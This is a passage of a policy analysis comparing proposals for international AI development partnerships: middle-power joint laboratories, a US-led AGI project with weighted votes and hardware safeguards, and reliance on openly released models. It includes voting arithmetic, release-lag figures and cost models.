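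If Washington did force a choice, a state that joined would lose American cooperation as well as paying the membership fee. In the invented example from the start, membership was worth 40 and the outside option 30. If the lost cooperation were worth 15, membership would be worth only 25, and the state would stay out whatever the voting rule.

Brookings recommends working within Pax Silica where interests overlap and building separate capacity elsewhere, especially in AI for industry and critical infrastructure. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likewise favors forming small groups with complementary strengths over pursuing full independence. A narrower project would be less provocative, but it wouldn't replace a general-purpose American model if access to it ended.

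### Would a joint laboratory distract from a treaty?

Another objection is that a CERN for AI would distract governments from negotiating a treaty to limit dangerous AI. The same ministers and technical experts would have to work on both, and governments that had spent billions on a laboratory might be less willing to restrict what it could train. If the laboratory built models as advanced as the leading companies' models, it would also become another competitor in the race that a treaty was meant to slow.

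Abecassis and colleagues argue the opposite, that states with their own frontier models would have more influence over international rules. A laboratory could also help enforce those rules. *Building CERN for AI*, for instance, proposes research on tamper-resistant hardware that could help verify how people use AI chips. The objection seems stronger against a project on Leicht's scale, which would need most of its members' political attention, than against a small laboratory for testing and verification.

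So far, the safety talks have attracted more signatures than the laboratories. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, backed a call for mandatory testing and for work on a new UN institution. The statement isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign it.

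### What governments had promised by December 2026

Governments had signed several AI agreements by early December 2026, but no government seems to have publicly committed money, chips or staff to any of the three partnerships proposed in 2025. The closest thing to a commitment is still EuroHPC's gigafactory scheme, which involves no common model.

The newer agreements are about other things:

- On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed a Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains and agreed to set up working groups. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.
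- Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a safety pledge with ten AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger. It was unclear how anyone would enforce this.
- Britain and Canada renewed a security partnership in October. It covers standards, information-sharing and the evaluation of models, as described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

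There is some interest in going further. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) reported that the Airbus proposal was informing discussions with policymakers and national laboratories. Neither statement included a budget. Britain's prime minister wants a G20 agreement in November 2027, but Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico story, describes it as a pact on common standards.

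Governments are committing more firmly to national projects. Japan's Noetra programme, which develops models for robots and industry, has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests opening it to other governments as the first joint project. That would avoid designing a whole institution at once, but newcomers would join a programme that Japan had already shaped.

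### Bargaining among equals

Giving up the veto should be easier in a group of equals than in a body with one dominant member. If ten states have equal votes and need a two-thirds majority, seven can pass a decision and four can block it, so no state can do either alone. For this reason, Brookings recommends a supermajority for major allocations of resources. But a group of equals lacks a leader that can pay most of the bill or settle disputes over the benefits.

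Hosting is one such dispute, and Brookings notes that EU states still compete over where to put computing centres. Most of the designs would therefore spread the sites out, which could make a large training run less efficient. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated computing to keep only a marginal advantage in performance. If they are right, members can share out the data centres with little loss of performance, and the harder choice is where to put the researchers, who benefit from working together.

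Members would also disagree about whose companies should gain. For Airbus aircraft, France did the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Tan and colleagues imagine members splitting the work on AI models in a similar way, into pretraining, evaluation, fine-tuning and running the models. The shares would be less equal in practice, because a country that only evaluated models would probably learn little about how to train one.

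France and Canada already have leading companies, Mistral and Cohere. *Airbus for AI* would let such companies take part as their countries' national bodies, whereas Leicht would buy many of them and absorb their staff, largely disregarding their existing structures. Leicht's approach could avoid duplicated work, but it demands the most from the countries that have the most to contribute. Other members might object just as strongly to *Airbus for AI* if their money mainly helped a French company. Tan and colleagues rule out permanent national quotas so that politics doesn't decide who does the work. This is probably good for the product, but it removes the guarantee of work that a government would want before paying.

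Leicht worries most about members leaving, and proposes that they commit most of their resources irrevocably. This would make it harder for Washington to lure a member away, but it would also weaken the right to leave, which often protects states that have no veto. A government that expected to lose important votes would be unwise to accept both an irrevocable commitment and the lack of a veto unless it could leave with a copy of the models.

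The Brookings proposal would let members keep their national projects and their partnerships with American or Chinese companies, as long as they didn't divert shared assets or endanger the group's security. The failure of the European Defence Community suggests that governments would find this much easier to accept than merging everything, but it would make the shared project smaller. In the earlier example, ten states that pooled €30 billion gained a nine-month lead over a state building alone, after a year of treaty talks. If each kept 30% of its money for national projects, the shared site would have 532,000 H100 equivalents instead of 760,000, and the lead would shrink to about six months. Losing one of the ten members would shorten the lead by only about one month, unless that member hosted the machines or employed the best researchers.

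## A US-led body with weighted votes

A partnership of middle powers has no dominant member, but it would start well behind the American companies. States could instead bring in the United States and accept that it will want most of the votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a body in detail and includes a draft treaty. The project, modelled on Intelsat, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would get meaningful influence over a few decisions (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

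### Nine founders and a limit on outside training

The founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including France and China, could buy in later. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join.

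The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members could train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 operations only if the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The project is meant to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

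The limit would also put pressure on countries that stay out. Non-members that respect it and don't attack members would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other non-members out of trade in AI.

A limit of 10^27 operations looks too high to create a monopoly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, the project would have to cut any limit by about five-sixths every year to restrain the same capabilities.

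The draft treaty lets the project change the limit, but doesn't include this power in its list of major decisions. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore lower the limit by itself. The list also omits the approval of outside training runs, so the United States could perhaps approve an American company's run and refuse a German one.

### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, which the proposal divides as follows:

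- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, deploying models, releasing weights and amending the treaty.

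All the other shareholders together hold 48%, so no major decision can pass without the United States. To reach two thirds, it needs another 14.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed for most important decisions in Intelsat. The other founders' 15% would bring the total to 67%, a third of a point above the threshold, so the non-founders cannot block a decision that all nine founders support. If another founder refused, the United States could seek votes from the non-founders, who hold up to 33%.

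An equal split of the 15% would give each of the eight founders just under 1.9%. If they split it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well under 1% and might not get a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

The proposal's summary also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four founders could block one, however few votes they held. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote. The United States could then release a model's weights or amend the treaty without any other founder's support, if enough non-founders agreed. The omission may be an oversight, but it removes the allies' best protection.

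Companies and individuals can own equity but can't vote, and the draft doesn't specify whether "two thirds" refers to all equity or only to voting equity. The table assumes that only voting equity counts.

| Who holds voting equity | US share of votes | US and other founders | Can the US pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments hold all 100 points | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
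| Companies hold 11.5 points | 58.8% | 75.7% | No |
| Companies hold 23 points | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity has votes | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States reaches two thirds by itself once companies hold 22 points, because its 52 points are two thirds of the remaining 78. It might also start with that much control, since the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The status of the 10% for countries in good standing is unclear, because the proposal lists influence as a benefit of membership and many of those countries would not be members.

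If "two thirds" refers to all equity, however, company shares have the same effect as votes against. Companies hold 23 points, so governments with just over 10.3 points could block a major decision. The other founders have 15. The allies could therefore have a strong collective veto or none, depending on a definition the draft doesn't give.

### Why Washington might agree, and the author's doubts

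The proposal gives the United States several reasons to join. Allies would share the costs and contribute researchers, and American researchers who distrust a purely national project might be more willing to work on it. They could also guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines. If Washington refused, the allies could threaten to withhold those supplies, close their markets or build a rival project. The author thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining.

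Cost-sharing seems the weakest of these reasons. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as the proposal forecasts, the other founders' 15% would be worth $150 billion. But costs would have to rise more than a thousandfold in about four years to reach that level. For the $6.6 billion run that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028, the other founders' share would be about $1 billion, roughly what OpenAI expected to spend on compute each week in 2026.

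Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it can't currently replace TSMC or ASML. This gives the allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in the 1964 Intelsat negotiations, but it could also slow the talks.

The allies' main reason to join is fear of being left out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. Its board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain an overwhelming economic and military lead, and outsiders would have only what it chose to give them. The note treats this as a possibility to prepare for, since nobody knows how fast or concentrated such progress would be.

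The author is tentative about the whole plan, calling it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and worries mainly about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and the lack of any close precedent. The author also accepts that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, adds that the author has become "more hesitant" since first writing it, for two reasons that weaken the case for a monopoly. The author now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

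### Physical safeguards in place of votes

Since nobody could make the United States obey a vote it had lost, the proposal adds three physical safeguards.

The first is to put half of the project's compute outside the United States. If Washington seized the machines on its territory, the allies would still have the rest. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States could replace its losses far more easily than the allies. The allies' half might also be spread over eight countries, which would have to connect their sites before using them for one large training run.

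The leaders of every founding state would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, meant to stop the United States from taking them over once they have produced AGI. If a switch works by sending a signal to the chips, though, the host can defeat it by cutting the connection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design without this weakness. The chips would need a regularly renewed cryptographic licence and would stop working when it ran out, so cutting the connection would turn them off.

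Ansari says these switches are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Chips with such controls might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The project could start using them before they are widespread, since it needs only enough for its own sites. Requiring several governments to approve each training run cryptographically is further off. Ansari calls it speculative, partly because nobody has worked out what happens when one government fails to respond.

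A switch that any founder can use alone is also a veto over the whole project. If each of the eight allies had an independent 1% chance of using it in a given year, the project would have about an 8% chance of being shut down that year. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk, but would leave an ally with no protection if the others sided with Washington.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see such a mutual veto as valuable mainly for leverage. They don't expect states to use it regularly, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it to negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology. A state that makes its own chips could still escape the veto by producing new ones without the controls, though this would take time and give the others a chance to react. The United States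 could move faster, because its companies already own millions of chips without these controls.

The Forethought proposal concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owns. The US would find that easier to accept, but mainly because it would restrain the US less. A founder with 2% of the chips could destroy only 2% of the project's capacity. The allies might be wary of switches too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter countries from using the chips, even among allies.

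The third safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide control of them among the founders, so that at least two thirds must agree to decrypt them. The suggested method is Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If the line is replaced with a fifth-degree curve, finding the key takes six points. Each of the nine founders would get one point, so any six could decrypt the weights together.

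This safeguard would physically enforce the six-founder rule that the draft treaty omits. It would also let six allies decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the United States could veto the same release in a formal vote. It might therefore object to this safeguard as well.

The encryption protects the weights in storage, but chips normally need them decrypted to train or run the model, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them then. Some chips can hide data even from their owner, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that the versions of this protection for AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, as a frontier training run would require. The contractor's staff would also know how they had trained the model, so an American government that broke the treaty could have them train another.

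These weaknesses would matter most just after the project succeeded. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it no longer has a reason to share. The safeguards therefore have to work when the United States has the most to gain by breaking them. Forethought's Intelsat report leaves open whether any technical measure could hold a member to its promises once it had a decisive advantage.

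### Belfield's partnership, with consultation instead of votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership with democratic allies and Western companies, but the allies would probably have no formal votes.

| | Forethought | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others, including China, can buy in | The United States and democratic allies, including Taiwan; no adversaries |
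| Allies' control | Votes, with a say on major decisions | Consultation and the right to withdraw |
| Location of compute | Half in the United States | In the United States |
| Training outside the project | Needs approval above 10^27 operations | No ban, but the project gets the best chips first |
| Finished models | Encrypted and owned by the project | Access through an interface, or monitored copies in member states |
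| First step | A treaty | A pilot project |

Belfield expects the United States to reject any voting rule that risks gridlock or defeat. Allies would instead negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns later and leave if unhappy. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partners. A country's tier reflects its payments and affects how much technology it receives and when it gets access. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most partners broadly satisfied, because they could otherwise withdraw.

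An ally's threat to leave would carry less weight once it had paid for machines on American soil. Belfield suggests building in stages, with a decision about the next cluster every one to two years, so a dissatisfied ally could at least refuse to pay for the next one. But if chipmakers eventually sold their newest chips only to the partnership, an ally that left would struggle to build anything comparable, even though no treaty forbade it.

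Belfield's plan could still protect some allies better than Forethought's. If a licensed company or agency in an ally's own country held a copy of the model, the ally could keep using it after a dispute, unless the monitoring system let Washington turn that copy off. Under Forethought's plan, an ally would have votes but no usable copy of its own.

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but, as Belfield notes, they had no part in its decisions, and the United States afterwards denied them access to the bomb. Britain was free to build its own and tested one in 1952, but an ally in a similar position under Forethought's treaty would have promised not to train a large model without permission.

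### Should a smaller ally accept?

The case for accepting is that the United States may build AGI anyway. An ally that stays out would have no vote and perhaps no access, so even a weak say would be an improvement. Most allies would also give up little at first, since they have no programme close to 10^27 operations.

In the invented example from the start, membership was worth 40 and the outside option 30. If an American monopoly would reduce the outside option to 0, the lowest acceptable *p*, the chance that the project honours the ally's access share, falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An ally that fears exclusion should therefore tolerate much more doubt about whether it will get its share.

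The case against joining is that the ban weakens the ally's position after it joins. If the ally runs down its laboratories, leaving would mean years of rebuilding, and it could lose its trade in AI if it trained a large model without permission. Suppose this lowers its outside option to −20. The United States could then raise fees or restrict access until membership was also worth −20, and the ally would still gain nothing by leaving. If the chance that the United States does this is *x*, joining is worth 40(1 − *x*) − 20*x*, or 40 − 60*x*. An ally whose outside option before joining is 0 should accept if *x* is below two thirds. If that option is worth 30, it should accept only if *x* is below one sixth.

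The decision to join thus depends heavily on how bad exclusion would be. Under Forethought's proposal, it would be fairly comfortable for a non-member in good standing, which would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits without paying a fee. But its position would be insecure, because the members would decide whether it was still in good standing. It might also have little hardware of its own, since the draft lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership.

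The American order that interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 gives allies good reason to take *x* seriously. One reader on the forum LessWrong called the voting scheme in Forethought's proposal a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, and doubted that Europe would trust Washington enough to sign. The reader wrongly gave the Five Eyes 67% of the votes, which is the combined share of all nine founders. But the complaint is correct about ordinary decisions, because the United States can pass them even if every other member votes against them.

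The allies' bargaining power is greatest before they sign. The author suggests that they form a coalition before talks with Washington begin. The coalition could insist that the treaty include the six-founder rule and make any change to the training limit a major decision. It could also ask for the limit to lapse for any member that loses its access, although this would help only members that had kept enough chips and staff to start again.

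New Zealand would risk little by joining, because it has almost no prospect of building a frontier model alone. The Netherlands would risk more if it guaranteed supplies of ASML's machines as part of the deal, because it would give up its strongest way to press the United States to keep its promises.

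## When the product is an openly released model

The American-led project would encrypt its models and split the key among its founders. A shared facility could instead publish the weights of the models it trains. Members could then be sure of keeping each finished model, but every state that had paid nothing could keep it too.

### What publication changes

While ten states train a model together, they share chip hours, which a host can withhold. Once they publish the finished weights, they lose control over who has the model and what people do with it.

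| | Chip hours | Closed model used through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner cut a state off? | Yes | Yes | No, once the state has a copy |
| Can the owner exclude non-members? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a vote still stop a particular use? | Yes | Yes, by ending access | No |

In the test for joining, publication raises *p*, the chance that a member receives what it paid for, almost to 1 for the model itself. It also raises *O*, the outside option, because non-members get the same model. If the members publish on the day they finish, the model is worth as much to non-members as to members, so it is no longer a reason to join. A state would then weigh the fee against the influence over training and the access to chips that members get.

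Open release also weakens a veto over use. A government that opposes border surveillance could perhaps stop a neighbour from using the shared machines for it, but not from running a downloaded model on its own computers. CERN's members similarly cannot control how its physics results are used, because CERN has a duty to publish them. Members that want to control how a model is used therefore have to act earlier, when they choose the training data or decide whether to release the model.

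### GPS, Galileo and a copy that keeps working

Satellite navigation is also free to outsiders, but its owner can withdraw it. The United States military runs GPS and lets anyone use the civilian signal. Through the 1990s it deliberately degraded that signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in this way. The United States can still deny the signal in a particular region.

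European governments built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because they didn't want to depend on GPS, which the US military runs. Galileo began initial services in December 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion. A GPS receiver needs a constant supply of new signals, whereas a model's weights, once downloaded, will run with no connection to the developer. Europeans would have had much less reason to pay for Galileo if they could have kept their own working copy of GPS.

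Galileo also has free riders. EU taxpayers fund it, but its open signal is free worldwide, and only an encrypted service is reserved for governments and other authorised users. When Britain left the EU, it lost its place in the secure service and considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion. It dropped the plan in 2020, and British phones still use Galileo's open signal. This suggests that a state that gets most of a service free may not pay billions for the rest, but the evidence is weak because Britain also had access to American military GPS.

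The comparison with GPS overstates the value of a downloaded model in one way. A GPS signal doesn't get worse with age, but a two-year-old model, though it still runs, is far behind its newest rivals. A state with a copy is assured of access to that model but not to the next one.

### How far open models are behind

The quality of the free alternative depends on the release lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a combined index to when a developer published the weights of an open model with the same score. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown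 to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags:

| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a combined index (Raschka) | November to December 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
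| Cyberattack skills (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyberattack skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The two figures for the capabilities index differ because Epoch AI uses two definitions of catching up. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This gives an average lag of four months. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average is six months. Epoch AI also found a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has not been closing by this measure.

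Open models' lag behind the frontier may have narrowed in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at 6–10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025 and 4–7 months for those of mid-2026. But the newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the top of that range. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

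Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, based its figure on how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

These figures probably understate the true gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of that test, it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A state using an open model is therefore only slightly behind if it mainly wants software written, but may be far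 behind if it wants research done.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

A state that plans to rely on open models depends on decisions by foreign companies. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October and, as promised, put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face 12 days later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. But Alibaba, which had published many earlier models, sold its new flagship Qwen4-Max only through an interface when the model launched on 16 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

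The research firm RedMonk sees open releases becoming more restricted in general. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of its analysis, developers are taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced it, published Llama 3.1 after 96 days, never published the larger Behemoth, and has since turned to closed models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is also stricter than its licence for Kimi K2.

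Money explains much of this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures reported in Tom's Hardware. A company that gives its weights away needs another source of income. Nvidia sells chips, Alibaba and Google sell cloud computing, and several Chinese developers receive support from a state fund of about $8 billion. If any of these sponsors loses interest, the releases it supports could stop even without a ban.

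Governments may also intervene. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the overseas deployment of restricted models. AsiaOne reported that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore not affect models that states have already downloaded, but licensing would give Beijing an opportunity to delay or refuse future ones. For now the draft looks lenient toward open releases, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

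American pressure concerns distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. The signatories eventually included Google and OpenAI. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web.

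The effect of a crackdown depends on how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Interconnects argues that it played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3. The second view seems more plausible because Kimi K3 beats the models it was supposedly distilled from on some tests, but neither side has shown how Moonshot trained it.

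The release of Ergo on 1 December makes the outside option less dependent on China. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the best open model on Raschka's index would be 177 days behind instead of 93. That setback of just under three months would be inconvenient but not disastrous for a state using open models.

### Paying for a head start

The earlier example had ten states pay €1 billion a year each for a shared site, and it valued each month of progress at €50 million a year to each state. Suppose now that outsiders can download an equally good model *R* months after the members get theirs. It makes no difference whether the facility publishes its own model after *R* months or a foreign company publishes one just as good. A member that loses its access can also fall back on the open model, so it risks only its head start and its chips. Compared with a state that uses open models,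 it gains from joining if

*p*(*mR* + *G*) + *S* − *L* > *f*

Here *m* is the value of a month's lead, *G* is the value of guaranteed chips for running models, and *S* is the value of a say in the training. *L*, the expected loss from being outvoted, now covers only losses that a non-member would avoid. The fee *f* is €1 billion and *p* is 0.9, as before.

If earlier access is the members' only benefit and they lose nothing in votes, the lead has to be worth €1 billion ÷ 0.9, or €1.11 billion a year. At €50 million a month, the lead has to last 22 months. But the members also reserve 40% of the chips for national use, as in the earlier arrangement for splitting the machine. An outsider could buy that many chips for €400 million a year at the example's prices, so *G* is €400 million. We set *S* at €100 million, which is a guess.

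| What the member gets | Lead at which paying breaks even |
|---|---|
| Earlier access only | 22 months |
| Earlier access and guaranteed chips | 14 months |
| Earlier access, guaranteed chips and a say over training | 12 months |
| The same, with the chips valued at the rental price | 7 months |

The last row applies to a state that would otherwise have to rent chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 30,400 chips cost about €670 million a year. Such a state might find membership worthwhile even with a fairly short lead, but mainly because it needs chips, which it could get more cheaply from a pool that did no joint training.

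Every €45 million a year in expected losses from votes adds another month to these figures.

On the evidence from 2026, the lead would be much too short. Even if the facility kept level with the best closed models on sale, open models would match it after about four months. Membership would then cost each state €360 million a year more than it was worth. A month's lead would have to be worth €150 million, three times the assumed value, for membership to break even. It might be worth that much in some uses, such as cyber defence, where a few months could matter a great deal, but a lead that short would hardly matter for translating tax forms.

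It is also generous to assume that the facility would keep level. In the earlier example, the shared site was 44 months behind the leading one in computing power. Borrowed methods could make up much of that difference, but if the facility's models were more than about four months behind the closed frontier, its members would do better to download another developer's.

If open releases stopped, the lead would grow by a month every month and pass the 12-month mark after eight months. Blocking Chinese developers from imitating American models might have a similar effect, since ChinaTalk estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. But a partnership that depended on imitation would fall behind too, so its members might gain no lead.

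States must decide whether to join before they know if releases will continue, because the example allowed 12 months for a treaty and 24 for construction. Joining is therefore a kind of insurance against releases stopping. Suppose the members' lead is four months if releases continue and averages 30 months if they stop. The state loses €360 million a year in the first case and gains €810 million a year in the second, so it should join if it thinks the chance of releases stopping is above about 31%. This again assumes that the facility keeps up with the frontier and that the state refuses to buy closed models from abroad. If either assumption fails, the required chance is higher.

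### The free-rider problem

A further difficulty for a facility that publishes its own models is that states may refuse to pay for something they would all like to exist. In the example, the ten states together spend €6 billion a year on joint training, which is 60% of their fees. Suppose the resulting model is worth €1.2 billion a year more to each state than the best alternative, and they publish it immediately. Together they gain €12 billion a year for €6 billion.

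A state that drops out still gets its €1.2 billion in benefits and saves €600 million. The other nine then pay €667 million each and still gain, so they have reason to continue without it, but each has the same incentive to drop out. With five members, each pays €1.2 billion and only breaks even, and with four, each loses money. Up to half of the group could therefore stay out without ending the project, and every government would prefer to be in that half. Countries that were never asked to join also get the model.

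One remedy is a treaty that, like CERN's, takes effect only when enough states have committed their money. Each large payer then knows that the project may fail without its contribution. This works only if governments believe the minimum will be enforced, and the C-17 partners went ahead without reaching theirs.

The members could also delay publication to give themselves a head start, but foreign releases limit how long it can last. If another developer publishes an equal model after four months, outsiders can use that one instead, so a longer embargo wouldn't extend the members' lead.

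Switzerland has paid for a model and given it away. In September 2025 two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters (its numerical weights), along with its training code and data documentation. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in over a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. At the standard six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of a 10^26 run. That would cost roughly $11 million at the earlier rental price.

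Public AI, the organisation that promotes the "Airbus for AI" proposal, offers Apertus to the public on machines in several countries. Each site can hold a full copy, so if one government withdraws its machines, the others can carry on. States didn't need a treaty on how to vote on the model's use. The arrangement works partly because the model cost little. A country might give away an $11 million model to help its researchers and support its minor languages, but it would think harder about giving away one that cost several billion.

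The EU can fund larger open models from a common budget. Article 12b(11) of the Regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 lets EuroHPC give free use of the Union's computing hours to projects that win an open competition to develop "open-frontier AI models". The developers must make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. Member states can contribute extra hours from their own shares, but these hours don't count towards what they owe EuroHPC.

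The free hours reduce free-riding inside the EU, since all 27 members pay into the EU budget, including the nine that didn't sign the gigafactory procurement agreement. They don't reduce free-riding elsewhere if the developers publish the weights worldwide. The article permits the free hours but sets no minimum. In the first phase, the Union's hours for AI development at all three large gigafactories would total about 144 million over five years, just enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations if no other project used any of them.

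### What a download leaves out

The case for relying on free models is weaker for a state with few chips. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes in their usual form, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Mozilla's recommended set-up for its predecessor, Kimi K3, uses 64 or more AI chips, and Mozilla's report describes such models as open but says most people who have them can't run them. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For a small ministry with one server, the lag is therefore longer than four months.

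A government can solve this by renting chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, €400 million a year would rent about 18,000 chips, enough to run some 285 copies of a model that needs 64. But the owner can end the lease, which brings back the problem that downloading the model was supposed to solve. A state that wants assured access needs hardware at home or a firm claim on a shared site. A compute partnership could therefore be useful to its members even if it never trained a model, and they would then have much less to vote on.

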